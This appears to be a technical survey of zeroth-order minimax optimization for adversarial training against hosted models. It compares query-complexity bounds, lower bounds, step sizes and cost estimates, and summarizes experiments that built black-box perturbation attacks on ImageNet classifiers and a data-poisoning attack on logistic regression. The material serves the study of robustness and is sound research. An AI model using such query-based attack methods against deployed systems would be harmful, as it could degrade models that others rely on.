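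| Round | ZO-Min-Max (x, y) | ZO-GDA (x, y) | ZO-GDMSA (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000, 0.498 | 1.000, 0.498 | 0.826, 0.871 |
| 2 | 0.901, 0.697 | 0.901, 0.746 | 0.660, 0.827 |
| 3 | 0.761, 0.726 | 0.751, 0.821 | 0.525, 0.677 |
| Queries per round | 4 | 3 | 8 |

ZO-GDMSA makes the most progress per round but not per query. With 24 queries, it completes three rounds and reaches x = 0.525, while ZO-Min-Max completes six and reaches x = 0.368. The extra ascent steps don't justify the queries they use here because the attacker's problem is easy, with κ only about 1.6.

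All three methods settle at (0.005, 0) instead of (0, 0). Both estimated slopes are zero there, although the true slope in y is 0.01. Halving μ halves this error, and central differences remove it because the loss is quadratic.

Too large a defender step size α can prevent convergence. With α = 0.6, ZO-GDA takes x to 0.40, −0.49 and −1.18 in rounds two to four, and the swings keep growing. On this loss, ZO-GDA diverges for any α above 0.5, whatever β is. ZO-Min-Max still converges at α = 0.6 and β = 0.25 because its attacker responds to the defender's current x.

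The step sizes in the proofs are far smaller than this problem needs. Here ℓ is about 3.24, so ZO-GDA's formula gives α ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, and the defender would need about 2.2 million rounds to halve x. ZO-GDMSA's formula gives α ≈ 0.0098, which halves x in about 35 rounds. The formulas are useful for choosing how the step sizes scale with κ, but their actual values are better tuned by experiment.

### Why the defender has to be slow

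*Zeroth-order algorithms for nonconvex–strongly-concave minimax problems with improved complexities* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the earlier paper, gives the full proofs. The argument tracks the squared distance between the attacker's y and the best attack y*(x).

Suppose first that x stays fixed. Strong concavity makes the slope towards the peak steeper the further away y is, and smoothness keeps a step of 1/(6ℓ) from overshooting badly. After one step, the expected squared distance is at most

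(1 − 1/(12κ)) × the old squared distance + a smoothing error of order μ²d_y³.

At κ = 10 each step removes a little under 1% of the squared distance, and halving it takes about 83 steps.

The number of directions matters because a noisy estimate can move y the wrong way. With 2(d + 6) directions, the estimate's mean squared length is at most three times that of the true gradient, plus a smoothing term. With a single direction, the corresponding bound has a factor of 2(d + 4) instead of three, or 6,152 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the attacker would need a much shorter step to get the same guarantee.

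Now let the defender move. The best attack shifts by at most κ times the distance x travels, so each defensive step undoes some of the attacker's progress. Combining the two effects, Wang and colleagues get

new squared distance ≤ (1 − 1/(24κ)) × old squared distance + 24κ³ × (distance x moved)² + smoothing error.

If the defender's moves have constant length and the smoothing error is negligible, the attacker's distance from the best attack levels off at no more than 24κ² times the length of one move. By smoothness, the resulting error in the defender's gradient is at most ℓ times that distance. Keeping this bound to at most a quarter of the estimated gradient's length requires α ≤ 1/(96κ²ℓ). With a defender step this small, one ascent step per round keeps the attacker nearly optimal.

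This rough calculation gives α of order κ⁻², but ZO-GDA's proof uses order κ⁻⁴. The number of rounds grows in inverse proportion to α, which contributes κ⁴ of the κ⁵ in the query bound, and the attacker's initial error contributes the remaining factor of κ. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase over the κ² of gradient-based methods to balancing the tuning parameters, particularly μ. The κ⁵ is an upper bound from one proof, and one ascent step per round may not need that many queries.

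Liu and colleagues analyze ZO-Min-Max by tracking a different quantity, the loss plus a multiple of the squared length of the attacker's last move. An ascent step raises the loss, but strong concavity makes the attacker's successive moves shorter, so this sum still falls when the steps are small enough. Errors in the gradient estimates raise the sum, so their bound contains terms that do not shrink with more rounds.

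### What several ascent steps save

ZO-GDMSA removes the main reason the defender has to take small steps. If the attacker gets close to y*(x) before each descent step, the defender is in effect running ordinary gradient descent on g. Moving x by one unit changes the defender's gradient by at most ℓ directly and by at most κℓ through the shift in the best attack. So g is smooth with constant (1 + κ)ℓ, and the defender can use a step of order 1/(κℓ), which reduces the number of rounds to order κε⁻².

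The contraction determines how many steps the attacker needs per round. If D is the largest distance between two allowed perturbations, about 12κ ln(D²/ε²) steps bring the squared distance down to ε², apart from smoothing error. For κ = 10, ε = 0.1 and the budget of 64/255 used for CIFAR-10, that is about 390 steps from the worst possible start. Because each round starts from the previous attack, far fewer steps may be enough once x is moving slowly.

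Multiplying rounds by directions gives the total:

rounds × [d_x + ascent steps × d_y] = κε⁻² × [d_x + κ log(1/ε) d_y].

The attacker's share grows as κ² and the defender's as κ. At κ = 10 and ε = 0.1, ZO-GDA's factor κ⁵ is 100,000, while κ² log(1/ε) is about 230. These figures leave out the constants in both bounds, but the gap between them explains why extra ascent steps, which wasted queries in the small example, are worthwhile on badly conditioned problems.

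The journal version has the same bounds as the preprint for both methods. It omits the preprint's remark that ZO-GDMSA's query complexity becomes linear in κ when d_y is much smaller than 1/κ. That condition can never hold, because d_y is at least 1 and 1/κ is at most 1.

### Where ε⁻⁶ comes from

Liu and colleagues bound the squared stationarity measure of ZO-Min-Max by a constant times

1/T + 1/b + d/q,

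where T is the number of rounds, b the number of training examples in a batch, and d the dimension, which they take to be equal for both players. To bring the measure itself down to ε, each term must be of order ε². That requires T of order ε⁻², b of order ε⁻² and q of order dε⁻². The estimator tries every direction on every example in the batch, so a round takes about bq queries per player. The total is

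T × b × q = ε⁻² × ε⁻² × dε⁻² = dε⁻⁶.

Halving ε multiplies this by 64.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Alternating Projection Algorithms for General Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, list the query complexity of ZO-Min-Max as (d_x + d_y)ε⁻⁴ instead. This matches T × q, the query count without the factor b, when examples are not sampled. An, Liu and colleagues, in *Robust and Faster Zeroth-Order Minimax Optimization*, give κ⁶dε⁻⁶. Reviewers comparing methods should check which version a paper cites, since the extra factor of ε⁻² alone makes a 100-fold difference at ε = 0.1.

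The stochastic versions of ZO-GDA and ZO-GDMSA reach ε⁻⁴ with sampled examples by drawing a new random example for each direction. One batch of order dε⁻² pairs then averages out the randomness from both the directions and the examples, whereas evaluating every direction on every example takes order dε⁻⁴ queries for the same accuracy. A defender can also use this pairing in ZO-Min-Max, without extra queries, when estimating the gradient with respect to x.

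### Comparing the bounds

The bounds in the next table omit constants, and the noisy column treats the variance of the sampled gradients as a constant. "Both players" means Liu and colleagues' projected-step measure, and "worst-case loss" means the length of the gradient of g.

| Method | Attacker's problem | Queries, exact losses | Queries, noisy losses | Stationarity measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
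| ZO-Min-Max | Strongly concave | (d_x+d_y)ε⁻⁴ as Xu and colleagues list it | dε⁻⁶ | Both players |
| ZO-GDA | Strongly concave | κ⁵(d_x+d_y)ε⁻² | κ⁵(d_x+d_y)ε⁻⁴ | Worst-case loss |
| ZO-GDMSA | Strongly concave | κ(d_x+κd_y log(1/ε))ε⁻² | κ(d_x+κd_y log(1/ε))ε⁻⁴ | Worst-case loss |
| ZO-VRGDA (variance reduction) | Strongly concave | None given | κ³(d_x+d_y)ε⁻³ | Worst-case loss |
| Acc-ZOMDA (momentum) | Strongly concave | None given | κ³(d_x+d_y)^(3/2)ε⁻³ or κ^(4.5)(d_x+d_y)^(3/4)ε⁻³ | Worst-case loss |
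| ZO-GDEGA | Strongly concave | κ²(d_x+d_y)ε⁻² | κ²(d_x+κd_y)ε⁻⁴ | Worst-case loss |
| ZO-AGP | Concave | (d_x+d_y)ε⁻⁴ | None given | Both players |
| ZO-GDEGA | Concave | (d_x+d_y)ε⁻⁶ | d_xε⁻⁶+d_yε⁻⁸ | Worst-case loss, smoothed |

Rows with different stationarity measures are not directly comparable. An and colleagues show that, for strongly concave problems, reaching ε in the worst-case loss can require reaching ε/κ in the measure for both players. Replacing ε with ε/κ multiplies the ZO-Min-Max bound by κ⁶. The reverse conversion takes fewer extra queries. Starting from an ε-stationary x, Wang and colleagues find a matching y with about κd_y log(1/ε) additional queries if losses are exact, or d_y/ε² if they are noisy.

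ZO-VRGDA reuses earlier gradient estimates and corrects them with differences between consecutive points, while Acc-ZOMDA averages new estimates with old ones. Both have bounds that scale as ε⁻³ under noise, and ZO-VRGDA's is better than ZO-GDMSA's bound under noise when 1/ε is well above κ. The first of the two bounds for Acc-ZOMDA comes from Xu and colleagues and the second from An and colleagues. The journal version of Wang and colleagues' work points out that both methods need a stronger assumption, that the individual sampled losses are smooth on average, not only that their mean is smooth. Both methods' corrections also compare the same random draw at two points, which a hosted model's own sampling usually prevents.

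The journal version also identifies a case in which noise does little harm. The strong growth condition, as Wang and colleagues call it, requires the mean squared length of a sampled gradient to be at most a fixed multiple of the true gradient's squared length. The noise then shrinks with the true gradient, and the stochastic methods recover the ε⁻² dependence of the exact case. The condition is plausible for a large model that fits every training example, because all the individual gradients vanish together. It is much less plausible when the noise comes from randomness in a hosted model's answers, which persists even where the average loss is flat.

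### When the attacker's problem is only concave

If the loss is concave in y but has no minimum curvature, τ is zero, κ is infinite and none of the strongly concave bounds applies. ZO-AGP, from Xu and colleagues, therefore subtracts a penalty (λ_t/2)‖y‖² from the attacker's loss in round t, which makes the loss strongly concave with constant at least λ_t. The penalty shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/4), so the penalised problem gradually approaches the original. The method estimates gradients by measuring the loss along every coordinate instead of sampling random directions.

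As the penalty weakens, the attacker follows x more slowly, so the defender has to slow down too. If both smoothness constants equal ℓ and β = 1/(10ℓ), the proof's settings give α of roughly 1/(380ℓ√t), while β stays fixed. The penalty is a drawback in adversarial training because it pulls y towards zero, while a real attacker would use the whole budget. With the same settings, λ_t is still 0.45ℓ after 10,000 rounds, so the defender may train against weakened attacks for a long time.

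ZO-GDEGA needs no penalty. Its attacker takes a trial step from y to a point z, estimates the gradient there against the defender's new x, and then takes the real step from y using that gradient. This extragradient step roughly doubles the attacker's queries per round. According to An and colleagues, the trial step approximates a more stable method in which each step uses the gradient at its end instead of at its start.

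Without strong concavity, g can have kinks where its gradient does not exist. An and colleagues therefore measure the gradient of a smoothed version, the Moreau envelope, whose value at x is the minimum over w of g(w) + ℓ‖w − x‖². If this gradient is small, x lies near a point where g is almost flat. By their calculation, ZO-AGP would need (d_x + d_y)ε⁻⁸ queries to meet the same standard, compared with ε⁻⁶ for ZO-GDEGA.

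An and colleagues also present ZO-GDEGA as tolerating larger smoothing steps. For strongly concave problems, they give the attacker's limit on μ as order κ^(−1/2)εd_y⁻¹ for ZO-GDEGA and κ⁻²εd_y^(−3/2) for ZO-GDA. Part of this gap arises because ZO-GDEGA uses unit-length directions and ZO-GDA uses longer Gaussian ones. In terms of the distance the input moves, both limits scale as 1/d_y and only the advantage in κ remains. ZO-GDMSA, which their comparison of single-loop methods omits, has the same limit on the attacker's distance as ZO-GDEGA.

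For strongly concave problems with exact losses, the choice between ZO-GDMSA and ZO-GDEGA depends mostly on the dimensions. The defender's dimension contributes κd_x to the bound for ZO-GDMSA and κ²d_x to the bound for ZO-GDEGA, so ZO-GDMSA looks better when the defender trains many more values than the attacker can change. When the attacker's dimension dominates, the two bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor, and ZO-GDEGA has no inner loop to tune.

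### What the experiments tested

Liu and colleagues tested ZO-Min-Max on two attack problems. In the first, the minimising player built a single perturbation to fool two ImageNet classifiers, Inception-V3 and ResNet-50, on two classes of 20 images each. The maximising player weighted the four combinations of classifier and class so that the perturbation had to work on the hardest combination. Only the minimising player lacked gradients, and it estimated them using q = 10 directions.

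For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, d/q is then about 15,000, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at this setting. The stationarity measure still fell, but it levelled off above the value reached with true gradients, and the final attack was slightly weaker for every combination. The experiment also reversed the two-speed rule, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.01.

The same experiment compared taking one ascent step with solving the inner problem completely, which Liu and colleagues could do by formula because there were only four weights. The complete solution sped up the early rounds, but ZO-Min-Max, which takes one step, eventually reached almost the same attack loss. This is encouraging for single-step methods, although finding the worst values for four weights is much easier than finding the worst change to thousands of pixels.

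In the second test, an attacker altered 15% of the training data for a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and neither player had access to gradients. ZO-Min-Max used q = 5, batches of 100 examples and 50,000 rounds, or about 60 million evaluations of the loss on single examples. The classifier's test accuracy fell from 94% on clean data to below 70%, a drop comparable to that caused by an attack with true gradients. ZO-Min-Max also did much more damage within 500 seconds than STABLEOPT, which fits a statistical model to past losses. An and colleagues later reported that data poisoned by ZO-GDEGA lowered accuracy by a further 2.1% to 7.9% compared with the other methods they tested.

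An error floor remained here too, as the theory predicts. More rounds shrink only the 1/T term and leave the 1/b and d/q terms unchanged. Shorter steps do not remove the floor from the bound either, because when neither player has access to gradients, the floor includes at least twice the variance of the attacker's gradient estimate. When progress stalls, a practitioner should therefore increase the batch size or the number of directions before adding rounds.

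Both inner problems were concave by design. In the ImageNet test, the loss was linear in the four weights, apart from a penalty that made it strongly concave. In the poisoning test, the inner player fitted a logistic regression with a squared penalty on its weights, which has a single optimum. Adversarial training has a maximising player that searches for perturbations to a deep network's input, and neither test had one. Both tests used the method to build attacks, so they provide little evidence about whether a defence trained this way would withstand them.

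Wang and colleagues' experiments in the journal version have the same limitation. A linear classifier minimises a loss while an opponent reweights the training examples, and a quadratic penalty on those weights makes the inner problem strongly concave. On datasets of up to 500 features, their methods performed about as well per round as versions with true gradients. However, they used d/ε² samples per estimate with ε = 0.01, which comes to 5 million samples for one estimate of a 500-value gradient. They ran the stochastic version of ZO-GDA with α = β = 0.01. That α is more than 38,000 times what the theorem allows for κ near 2.2, the value their settings imply. The good results are therefore evidence that the method works outside its guarantee, but they don't test the guarantee.

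### Performance on new data

The query bounds describe progress on the training loss. Zeng, Lei and Ying (2026) study performance on unseen data in *Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems*. They analyse stochastic descent-ascent with central differences along random directions, for losses that are smooth, convex in x and concave in y. After training on n examples, the excess risk on new data is at most of order 1/√n, which is the best possible dependence on n and matches the rate with true gradients.

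Zeng and colleagues use a stability proof, in which they replace one training example, run the same algorithm again and bound how far the final x and y move. If no single example changes them much, the result cannot depend heavily on accidents of the training set. The gradient estimates are unbiased for the smoothed loss, and smoothing preserves convexity in x and concavity in y, so they can analyse the method as though it had no bias. As a result, the stability bound places no limit on μ. The full risk bound still needs μ of order 1/√n or less, a limit far larger than the values in the descent-ascent proofs.

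To get the 1/√n rate, the defender uses a number of directions q proportional to d, a step size proportional to 1/√T, and about as many rounds T as there are training examples. With one example per round, that is roughly one pass through the data. Using fewer directions makes the result more sensitive to individual examples, because part of the stability bound grows as 1 + √(d/q). With 192 directions for a CIFAR-10 image, that factor is 5, compared with 2 when q = d.

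The result requires convexity in x, so it applies to linear classifiers and similar models but not to deep networks. The setup also uses a single y for all examples, which fits one perturbation added to every input better than a separate perturbation for each. The risk measure is weak because it averages over training runs before choosing the worst y, so the opponent must choose one response without knowing which x the training produced. An attacker who can query the finished model can adapt to it and do at least as much damage.

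## Calculating the number of queries needed

Calculating the number of queries from the bounds in the previous section requires values for their hidden constants. This example sets every hidden constant to 1, the condition number κ to 10 and the accuracy ε to 0.1. It uses one CIFAR-10 image, so d_y = 3,072, and a defence with d_x = 192, such as an added pattern with one value per colour in each 4 by 4 block of pixels.

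### One image and a small defence

With exact losses, ZO-GDA needs

κ⁵(d_x + d_y)ε⁻² = 100,000 × 3,264 × 100 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁰ queries,

and ZO-GDMSA needs

κ(d_x + κd_y ln(1/ε))ε⁻² = 10 × (192 + 70,735) × 100 ≈ 7.1 × 10⁷ queries.

The defence accounts for under 0.3% of the second total. Expanding it from 192 values to 3,072 would add only 4% to that total, because almost all the queries are used to search for attacks.

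| Method | Queries, exact losses | Queries, noisy losses |
|---|---|---|
| ZO-GDA | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 3.3 × 10¹² |
| ZO-GDMSA | 7.1 × 10⁷ | 7.1 × 10⁹ |
| ZO-GDEGA | 3.3 × 10⁷ | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| ZO-VRGDA | None given | 3.3 × 10⁹ |

The true constants are much larger than 1, as the step size for ZO-GDA shows. With ℓ = 1, the formula of Wang and colleagues gives

α = 1/(82,944 × 10² × 11² × 2) ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

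Setting the constants to 1 also gives κ⁵ε⁻² = 10⁷ rounds. If the gradient has length 1 throughout, x moves at most 0.005 in total, which is slightly more than one step of one colour value on the 255-step scale.

A rough recount with the prescribed step sizes is more realistic. Each round lowers the worst-case loss g by about α times the squared length of g's gradient. While that length is near 0.1, ZO-GDA lowers g by about 5 × 10⁻¹² per round, so lowering g by 1 takes 2 × 10¹¹ rounds. At about 6,550 queries per round, the total is 1.3 × 10¹⁵ queries, or 40,000 times the first figure for ZO-GDA. The same calculation for ZO-GDMSA, with 390 ascent steps per round, gives about 3 × 10¹⁰ queries, or 450 times that algorithm's first figure.

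These figures still help predict how the number of queries scales. Halving ε multiplies the ZO-GDA total by 4 with exact losses and by 16 with noisy ones, and doubling d_y nearly doubles it. The gap between ZO-GDA and ZO-GDMSA is large enough to distinguish them, and the recount widens it. ZO-GDMSA and ZO-GDEGA differ only by factors of two to four, which is too little to choose between them. Fewer queries may also be enough, because an upper bound only guarantees that a certain number is sufficient for every loss that meets the assumptions. How strict a given ε is also depends on the units of the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten makes every gradient ten times as long, so ε = 0.1 becomes ten times as strict.

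A practitioner can get a better forecast by running the method on a local model with true gradients and counting the rounds. Measuring every coordinate for both players takes 3,265 queries per round for one image, so 500 rounds would take about 1.6 million. The forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the local model resembles the hosted one.

### More training images

Because each of the n training images has its own perturbation, the attacker's variable is the whole list y₁, …, y_n, and d_y is 3,072n. That is about 3.1 million for 1,000 images and 154 million for the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's training set. The loss is an average:

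f(x, y₁, …, y_n) = (1/n) Σ f_i(x, y_i).

If a defender treats this average as a single black box, n increases the number of queries in two ways. The bound grows with d_y, which grows with n, and every evaluation of the average takes n queries. For 1,000 images, ZO-GDMSA would need about 7 × 10¹³ queries. The condition number κ also gets worse, because averaging divides the curvature in each y_i by n while the curvature in x can stay the same, so κ could rise from 10 to 10,000.

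Separability removes both problems. Changing y_i affects only f_i, so the defender can perturb all 1,000 images at once, read 1,000 separate losses and obtain one slope for each image. If each attack then ascends its own f_i instead of the average, κ is 10 again. The total falls to 1,000 × 7.1 × 10⁷ = 7.1 × 10¹⁰ queries. A single perturbation shared by all the images would take the same number of queries, since d_y would stay at 3,072 but each evaluation would still take 1,000 queries. *Near-Optimal Complexity of Finite-Sum Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) counts gradient queries the same way, with one for each example's gradient and n for a full gradient.

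The remaining factor of n is harder to avoid. The defender can update the attacks on a small batch of images each round, but the stored attacks on the other images then go out of date. With 50,000 images and batches of 100, each attack is updated about once every 500 rounds, while x keeps changing.

### Why dimension and accuracy multiply

A more efficient method might learn the useful directions once, using about d queries, and reuse them for the rest of the run. Separate lower bounds of d and ε⁻⁴ do not rule this out. For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, they require only 10,000 queries, the larger of the two bounds, whereas their product is about 31 million.

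Xia and Yuan (2026), in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*, prove that the product is unavoidable in the worst case. Finding an ε-stationary point of a smooth nonconvex function takes at least order dε⁻⁴ queries with stochastic values and dε⁻² with exact ones. Both bounds cover randomised methods that can query any point and use all earlier answers to choose the next query. In the stochastic case, the method may also evaluate the same random draw any number of times.

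The proof builds a function with a long chain of stages, each with a hidden random direction v perpendicular to the earlier ones. A bowl-shaped term has its lowest point a known distance A along v. Queries reveal nothing about the next stage until one lands close to that point, which requires a guess whose cosine with v is at least 15/16. Only points at the end of the chain have a small gradient, so a method can't stop early.

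Suppose the outsider queries a point q, measured from the previous stage's lowest point. After subtracting the known terms, the answer is

4(√(1 + ‖q − Av‖²) − 1).

The outsider knows A and the length of q, so they can learn only the inner product of q and v from this number. Each exact answer therefore gives at most one linear measurement of the hidden direction v. After n measurements in d dimensions, the outsider knows on average a fraction n/d of v's squared length. With 192 measurements and d = 3,072, that fraction is 1/16, and the best guess has a cosine of about 0.25 with v. Reaching a cosine of 15/16 takes about 2,700 measurements. Knowing v hardly helps with finding the next direction, so every stage takes order d queries. The chain has order ε⁻² stages, so the total is order dε⁻² queries.

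With noise, each stage takes order dε⁻² queries instead of d. The noise needs careful design, because a method that reuses a random draw could otherwise cancel it. If the noise were linear in q, for example, three queries on one draw would eliminate it. Xia and Yuan build the noise from the same functions of q as the signal, so any combination of answers that cancels the noise also cancels the information about v.

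These bounds need a high enough dimension, since every stage uses a new perpendicular direction. Let B be the smaller of ℓΔ and L₀², where Δ is the most the function can fall from its starting value and L₀ bounds its slope. The exact-value theorem requires

ε² ≤ c₀B and d ≥ C(B/ε²) ln(2 + B/ε²),

where c₀ and C are fixed constants whose values the theorem does not give. For B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the second condition is d ≥ 460C. A problem with 3,072 values meets it if C is at most about 6.6, but one with 192 values needs C below 0.42. If C were 1, the theorem would cover the 192-value defence only for ε above about 0.14. The stochastic condition is about twice as demanding for L₀ = 1.

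### From minimisation to minimax

The bounds apply to minimisation, but a short construction carries them over. Take any hard function h and set

f(x, y) = h(x) − (τ/2)‖y‖².

The attacker's best choice is always y = 0, so g(x) = h(x). The loss is strongly concave in y with constant τ, and it is smooth because h is. The outsider can recover h(x) from each answer by adding back the known penalty. A minimax method that beat the lower bound would also minimise h with fewer queries than the bound allows, which is impossible. The same bounds therefore apply to minimax problems, with d_x in place of d. With constants of 1, a 3,072-value defence needs at least about 310,000 queries with exact losses and 31 million with noisy ones. For 192 values, the figures are 19,200 and 1.9 million, if the theorem applies at all.

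The attacker has nothing to do in this construction, so neither d_y nor κ appears in the result. Zhang, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, use a different one, which places the hard function in the attacker's variable and ties the players together:

f(x, y) = αh(βy) − (ν/2)‖y − γx‖².

Here α, β, γ and ν are scaling constants. If the gradient of g is small at x, then the gradient of h is small at βγx, so here too, solving the minimax problem solves the minimisation problem. For methods that receive noisy gradients, this gives a lower bound of order κε⁻⁴, which matches the best known algorithms.

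The two papers can be combined, although neither does so. The quadratic term is known, so each value of f gives exactly one value of h. Using Xia and Yuan's hard function as h appears to give a lower bound of order κdε⁻⁴ for noisy values when d_x = d_y = d. With exact values, the same substitution still gives dε⁻², without the factor of κ.

### What remains hard with gradients

Some of these queries would still be needed even if the provider returned gradients. Pan and Li (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex–PŁ Minimax Optimization*, report that the optimal number of exact gradients under strong concavity is √κε⁻², up to logarithms. They prove that this number rises to κε⁻² under the weaker Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition. The PŁ condition allows several equally good attacks but requires the loss to be steep wherever it is well below its maximum.

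When the attacker's problem is only concave, *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Pan, Zheng and Li, 2026) proves bounds of ε⁻³ for the smoothed worst-case loss and ε⁻⁵ᐟ² for stationarity of both players, and gives an algorithm that attains both. *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) proves that noisy gradients raise the first bound to ε⁻⁶. *Lower Bounds for Stochastic First-Order Algorithms with Variance Reduction* (Song and Xu, 2026) finds that variance reduction does not help, since the bound is ε⁻⁶ even for methods that evaluate one random draw at several points.

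The table gives these bounds, with their values for κ = 10, ε = 0.1 and constants of 1 in brackets.

| Attacker's problem | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | √κε⁻² (316) | κε⁻⁴ (100,000) |
| PŁ condition | κε⁻² (1,000) | Not covered |
| Concave, smoothed worst-case loss | ε⁻³ (1,000) | ε⁻⁶ (1 million) |
| Concave, both players | ε⁻⁵ᐟ² (316) | Not covered |

Only some of these bounds apply to query-only methods. The results of Pan and Li and of Pan and colleagues cover every deterministic gradient method. They also cover deterministic coordinate methods such as ZO-AGP, because a method that uses only function values is a gradient method that ignores the gradients. The other bounds in the table cover only "zero-respecting" methods, which leave each variable at zero until some gradient has a nonzero entry for it. ZO-GDA and ZO-GDMSA step along random directions,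 which changes every variable at once, so these bounds do not formally apply to them.

### The open question about κ

When queries return exact losses, the proven lower bound for query-only methods under strong concavity does not depend on κ. The upper bounds for ZO-GDMSA and ZO-GDEGA grow as κ² when the attacker's dimension dominates, so the gap is a factor of about 100 at κ = 10 and 10,000 at κ = 100.

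Much of the uncertainty probably comes from the algorithms and their proofs. With exact losses, an outsider can estimate every coordinate of the gradient using a very small μ and feed the result to an optimal gradient method. If that method tolerates small gradient errors, it would need about √κ(d_x + d_y)ε⁻² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the running example that is about 1 million, compared with 71 million for ZO-GDMSA. The uncertainty would then shrink from κ² to √κ.

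For noisy losses, ZO-GDMSA needs at most on the order of κ²dε⁻⁴ log(1/ε) queries when the minimization and maximization variables both have dimension d. If the combined construction above holds, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of κ log(1/ε), or about 23 in the example. Without smoothness, the known bounds are worse, and the one in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) grows as d³.

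### When every answer has fresh noise

The stochastic bounds so far assume that the method can reuse a random draw, but a hosted model's own sampling usually prevents this. Loginov, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, analyse the case without reuse and find that the number of queries grows as d² even for strongly convex functions with bounded curvature.

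They measure accuracy ε by the excess value of the function, not its gradient, and describe smoothness by an order β above 2. At β = 3, the second derivatives change at most in proportion to the distance moved. The number of queries required is of order

d²ε^(−β/(β−1)),

and their algorithm attains it. Greater smoothness improves the exponent of ε but leaves d² unchanged. For d = 3,072, ε = 0.1, β = 3 and noise of standard deviation 1, this comes to about 3 × 10⁸ queries with constants of 1.

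An attacker with a strongly concave loss faces this problem for each fixed x, because maximising a strongly concave loss is the same as minimising a strongly convex one. The reduction with y = 0 extends the bound to the defender. Averaging repeated answers doesn't reduce the total number of queries. The required number is proportional to the noise variance, so averaging four answers at each point cuts the number of points to a quarter but takes four times as many queries per point.

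### Money and time

Wang and colleagues list a method that takes on the order of κ²ε⁻² gradients when the trainer has full access to the model, or 10,000 in the example. One backward pass through the model and the defence computes both players' gradients, regardless of their dimensions. If a gradient takes as much computing as three queries, the run takes as much as 30,000 queries, and ZO-GDMSA uses about 2,400 times that number.

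The next table is based on the earlier estimate for GPT-6 Luna of $100 per million queries of 1,000 input tokens each, and on an assumed limit of 10,000 queries per minute.

| Task, with constants of 1 | Queries | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for 192 values, exact losses | 19,200 | $2 | 2 minutes |
| ZO-GDMSA, exact losses | 7.1 × 10⁷ | $7,100 | 5 days |
| ZO-GDMSA, noisy losses | 7.1 × 10⁹ | $710,000 | 16 months |
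| ZO-GDA, exact losses | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | $3.3 million | 6 years |
| ZO-GDMSA, exact losses, 1,000 images | 7.1 × 10¹⁰ | $7.1 million | 13 years |

On GPT-6 Sol, every cost is 20 times higher. The noisy row assumes that the defender can reuse random draws.

A higher rate limit can shorten these times only so far, because each update has to wait for the previous one. With constants of 1, ZO-GDMSA makes about 24,000 updates. If each batch of queries takes a second to return, the run lasts at least 6.7 hours. ZO-GDA needs 10 million rounds, which would take 116 days. The accelerated method of Loginov and colleagues needs only on the order of √κ log(1/ε) rounds of parallel queries on strongly convex problems, so it suits an interface that accepts large batches but responds slowly.

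### Structure that lowers the cost

The worst-case functions curve in every direction and hide a new direction at each stage. A real loss may depend on only r combinations of the d input values, in which case the relevant dimension is r. Random-direction methods benefit even when those combinations are unknown, because movement in the other directions doesn't change the loss. That movement is harmless to a defender whose x is unrestricted, but it uses up part of an attacker's perturbation budget.

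If only a few entries of the gradient are large, an estimator that exploits this sparsity can use fewer queries. Compressed sensing can recover a d-dimensional vector with s nonzero entries from about s ln(d/s) random measurements, up to a constant factor. For s = 50 and d = 3,072, that is about 200 measurements before the constant, instead of 3,072. The saving disappears if the many small entries together make up much of the gradient.

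The shape of the allowed set can also affect the number of queries. Loginov and colleagues study convex problems that limit the sum of the absolute values of the variables, which suits attacks on a few pixels. When smoothness is measured in a way that matches this limit, the dependence on dimension falls from d² to d log²(2d), which is about 40 times smaller for d = 3,072. Their strongly convex bound also improves, from d² to d^(3/2) for β = 3, if the smoothness condition limits the combined size of all the changes in the second derivatives and not just the change in the worst direction.

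A defender can also lower the dimension by restricting the attacker to 192 block values. This cuts the ZO-GDMSA total from 71 million to 4.6 million queries, which would cost about $460 and take under eight hours at the assumed rate. But the defender then trains only against block-shaped attacks, and still has to test the defence against attackers who can change every pixel.

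## Checking whether the loss is smooth

The query counts in the previous section assume that the loss is smooth with constant ℓ. Many deployed systems break this assumption. In some, the slope of the loss jumps, so no finite ℓ is large enough. In others, ℓ is finite but so large that the step sizes in the proofs are too small to be useful. A shorter probe can compensate for a large ℓ but can't remove a jump in the slope.

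### Kinks inside the network

Many image classifiers are built from ReLUs, units that output max(z, 0). The slope of a ReLU is 0 when z is negative and 1 when z is positive. Two inputs on either side of zero can be arbitrarily close, but their slopes still differ by 1, so the slope has no finite Lipschitz constant ℓ. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of a group of values, has the same jump in slope because max(a, b) = b + max(a − b, 0).

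Suppose the loss is the output of a single ReLU and z = −0.005, where the true slope is 0. A forward difference with μ = 0.01 crosses the kink and returns

[max(0.005, 0) − max(−0.005, 0)] / 0.01 = 0.5.

With μ = 0.004, the probe stops short of the kink and returns the correct slope of 0. On a smooth loss, halving μ halves the worst possible error. On this loss, an input μ/2 below the kink gives the same wrong slope of 0.5 for any μ, although a smaller μ makes such inputs rarer.

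Second derivatives don't reveal these kinks, because a ReLU network is linear between them and its own curvature is zero at almost every input. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) makes the same point about a network's weights. With β-GELU, a smooth substitute for the ReLU, the network's own contribution to the curvature is large only within about 1/β of where the kinks would be. A smooth activation therefore looks like a kink when the probe is much longer than 1/β.

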